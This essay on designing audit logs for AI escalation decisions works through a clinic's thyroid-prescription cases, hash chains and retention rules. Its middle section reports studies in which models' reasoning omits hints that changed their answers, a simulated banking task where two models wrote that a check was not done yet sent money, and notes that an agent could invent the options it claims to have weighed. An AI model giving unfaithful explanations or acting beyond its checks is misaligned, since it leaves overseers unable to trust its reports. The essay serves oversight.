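| Model's explanation | "Escalated because the patient reports tiredness" | "Stable dose, no symptoms, recent test" |
| Recipient | Dr. Lee, physician on duty, 09:02:41 | Pharmacy, 09:05:02 |
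| Review | Opened at 11:15:20; read the answers and dispensing history; decided at 11:21:05 | No prior review |
| Decision and reason | Override: 30 days only, and a blood test. "No test for over a year" | Renewed automatically |
| Outcome | November 9: the test shows too much thyroid hormone. November 10: dose lowered | November 17: in a random later review, a physician finds a hospital letter of October 28 about an irregular heartbeat and calls the patient |

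An auditor can check the escalation of request 4417 by subtracting two dates. The record also shows that the rule about old tests caused the escalation and that the confidence trigger would not have escalated the request.

Request 4418 was a missed escalation, because too much thyroid medicine can cause or worsen an irregular heartbeat. All three triggers worked as written. The system couldn't read hospital letters, so raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 92% would have changed nothing. To catch similar cases, the clinic would have to give the system access to the letters or ask patients about recent hospital visits.

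That diagnosis is possible only because the record lists the triggers that did not fire, with the value each one measured. If the log kept only the triggers that fired, the entry for request 4418 would be blank, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the system had checked the date of the blood test or someone had turned the rule off. The clinic can also use the stored values to test other limits. With a limit of 150 days, the system would have escalated request 4418, and the clinic could count how many other requests would have gone to Dr. Lee that month.

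Sato's draft would supply much of the left-hand column, because it requires a record of the trigger, the times of each notification, the reviewer's identity and the decision. The entry for a decision has nine required fields, but none of them covers the model version or what later happened to the patient. The recorded sequence of events starts when a trigger fires, so the right-hand column would have to come from another log. Utah's monthly reports contain totals and sample excerpts, which couldn't replace either column.

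The reviewer's reason is the weakest field in any such record. The draft's controller must check that a required reason is present, but it may not judge the reason's quality, so "OK" would pass. Dr. Lee's reason, "No test for over a year", is short, but someone can check it against the file.

With small changes, the same table works for a loan or a contract. A lender would add the reasons it gave in the adverse action notice, and a legal department would keep its lawyer's reasoning in a separate record to protect privilege.

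### Why the model's explanation is not the trigger

The model's explanation for escalating request 4417 cited the patient's tiredness, which isn't on the clinic's list of danger signs and had no effect on the escalation. The patient had reported tiredness, and the explanation sounds medically sensible, so a manager who read only the explanation might conclude that the system was good at noticing symptoms and drop the rule about old tests.

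Language models don't always report what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't evidence that the model has reported what influenced it.

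Hints in exam questions are artificial, and the problem can be much rarer in ordinary use. In another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. These contradictions ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and neither study tested escalations.

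An accurate explanation can still mislead an auditor if the log doesn't also record what the model did. In the simulated banking task, two models wrote that a check had not been done but sent the money anyway. An auditor who saw only their explanations would have thought they had been careful.

When ordinary software applies the rule, it can write the trigger into the log, with the model's explanation in a separate field. The trigger is harder to record when the model itself decides to escalate, because no separate rule was applied. The log can then show that the model escalated and what information it had. To test whether the sentence about tiredness led to the escalation, an engineer could remove it, run the same model version again and see whether it still escalates. The engineer would have to repeat this many times, since models don't always give the same answer. The test also works only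 if the clinic has kept the exact input and can still run the old model.

Sato's draft separates the trigger class, which the controller sets, from a summary of the agent's own declaration. It also warns that an agent could invent the list of options it claims to have considered. The controller can check whether the earlier declarations the agent cites are in the log, but it can't verify that the agent weighed the options.

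### What a chain of hashes can prove

Suppose Dr. Lee had approved the full 90 days for request 4417 and the clinic later changed the record to hide it. A hash chain can reveal such an edit. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. In a chain, each record's hash is calculated from its own text and the hash of the record before it.

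In a simplified example, each record's content is a single number. Its check value is the last two digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous record's check value.

| Record | Content | Calculation | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 + 7 × 12 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 + 7 × 29 = 233 | 33 |

If someone changes record 2 from 45 to 46, its check value becomes 30, and the check value for record 3 changes from 33 to 40 even though nobody touched record 3. Anyone who kept the original 33 can see that the log has changed. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which no one knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

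A hash chain's protection depends on someone else holding a copy of a later hash. A clinic that controls the whole log could edit record 2 and recalculate every hash after it, and the chain would still look intact. If the clinic sends the latest hash to an outside party every evening, it can rewrite only the current day's records without being caught. The outside copy also reveals whether the clinic has deleted the last records it covers, which the chain alone wouldn't show.

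A chain can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the software stored the wrong date for a blood test, the chain would preserve the wrong date. It also can't reveal a request that never entered the log. To find missing requests, an auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of renewals that pharmacies received from the clinic. If the pharmacies have 640 and the log has 631, nine renewals have no record.

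Signatures have similar limits. In the draft, the reviewer's signature covers the event number, their identity, the decision and the time, but not the action they approved. The details of the action are in the request, which the controller signs, so an auditor has to check both signatures to show that Dr. Lee approved this particular prescription. Both signatures could be valid even if she never read the file, just as Cigna could have chained and signed denials that its doctors never read.

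### How long to keep the records

A record helps nobody if the clinic deletes it before the error comes to light. The minimum periods vary widely:

| Rule or proposal | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| AI Act, system logs | 6 months |
| Sato's draft, event log | 14 months (recommended) |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit applications | 25 months |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, many brokers' records | 3 to 6 years |
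| US health privacy law (HIPAA), required compliance documents | 6 years |

The European Commission's text of Article 26 sets the six-month minimum for organizations that use a system, as far as they control the logs. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both articles also require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which can be much longer. If the clinic had kept its logs for only six months, the woman who developed breast cancer 14 months after a normal mammogram would find no log of it. Since screening programs count cancers for up to two years after a normal result, a shorter period would be hard to defend as appropriate.

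Under a separate rule, banks and other financial institutions keep AI logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires, so the retention period depends on that law.

US rules on health and financial records add requirements for the logs. HIPAA requires healthcare organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It also requires them to keep certain documentation for six years, but it is unclear whether this includes every raw log. The Securities and Exchange Commission lets brokers store records either in a form that no one can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and the person responsible. The second option allows corrections but keeps the original recoverable, which would suit a clinic whose staff sometimes need to correct a wrong date.

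Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organization may not keep personal data longer than it needs to, and people can often have their data erased unless the organization needs it for a legal duty or legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law requires otherwise. An escalation record for a thyroid patient contains health data, which gets extra protection. If the clinic logs every request the AI system handled alone in the same detail, it will hold the most data about patients who never needed a physician's attention.

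Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain because deleting one record breaks the link to the next. Sato acknowledges the problem and refers to a companion document on cryptographic erasure. The usual approach is to encrypt the patient's data, store it outside the chain and put only a hash of it inside. When the clinic destroys the key, nobody can read the data, but the chain stays intact.

A plain hash can still leak information. If it covers a single yes-or-no answer about palpitations, anyone can hash both answers and see which matches. The clinic should add a long random number to the data before hashing and destroy that number along with the key. It could then keep the trigger, the thresholds and the software version for years, and delete the patient's conversation much earlier unless someone has complained or the case was in a review sample. After deleting the conversation, the clinic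 could still count how often each trigger fired, but it could no longer rerun the model on that case.

Reviewers have a privacy interest too. Records of how fast Dr. Lee works and how often she approves could help detect careless review, but her employer could also use them to push her to work faster. The draft treats its readiness score as personal data and forbids keeping the data behind it past the end of the day without the reviewer's consent. Yet it requires the event log to record the score and its five parts, and recommends keeping that log for 14 months. A clinic can't follow both rules if a reviewer refuses consent. It could avoid the conflict by keeping the opening and decision times, which an investigator needs, in each case record and leaving out the estimate of the reviewer's emotional state.
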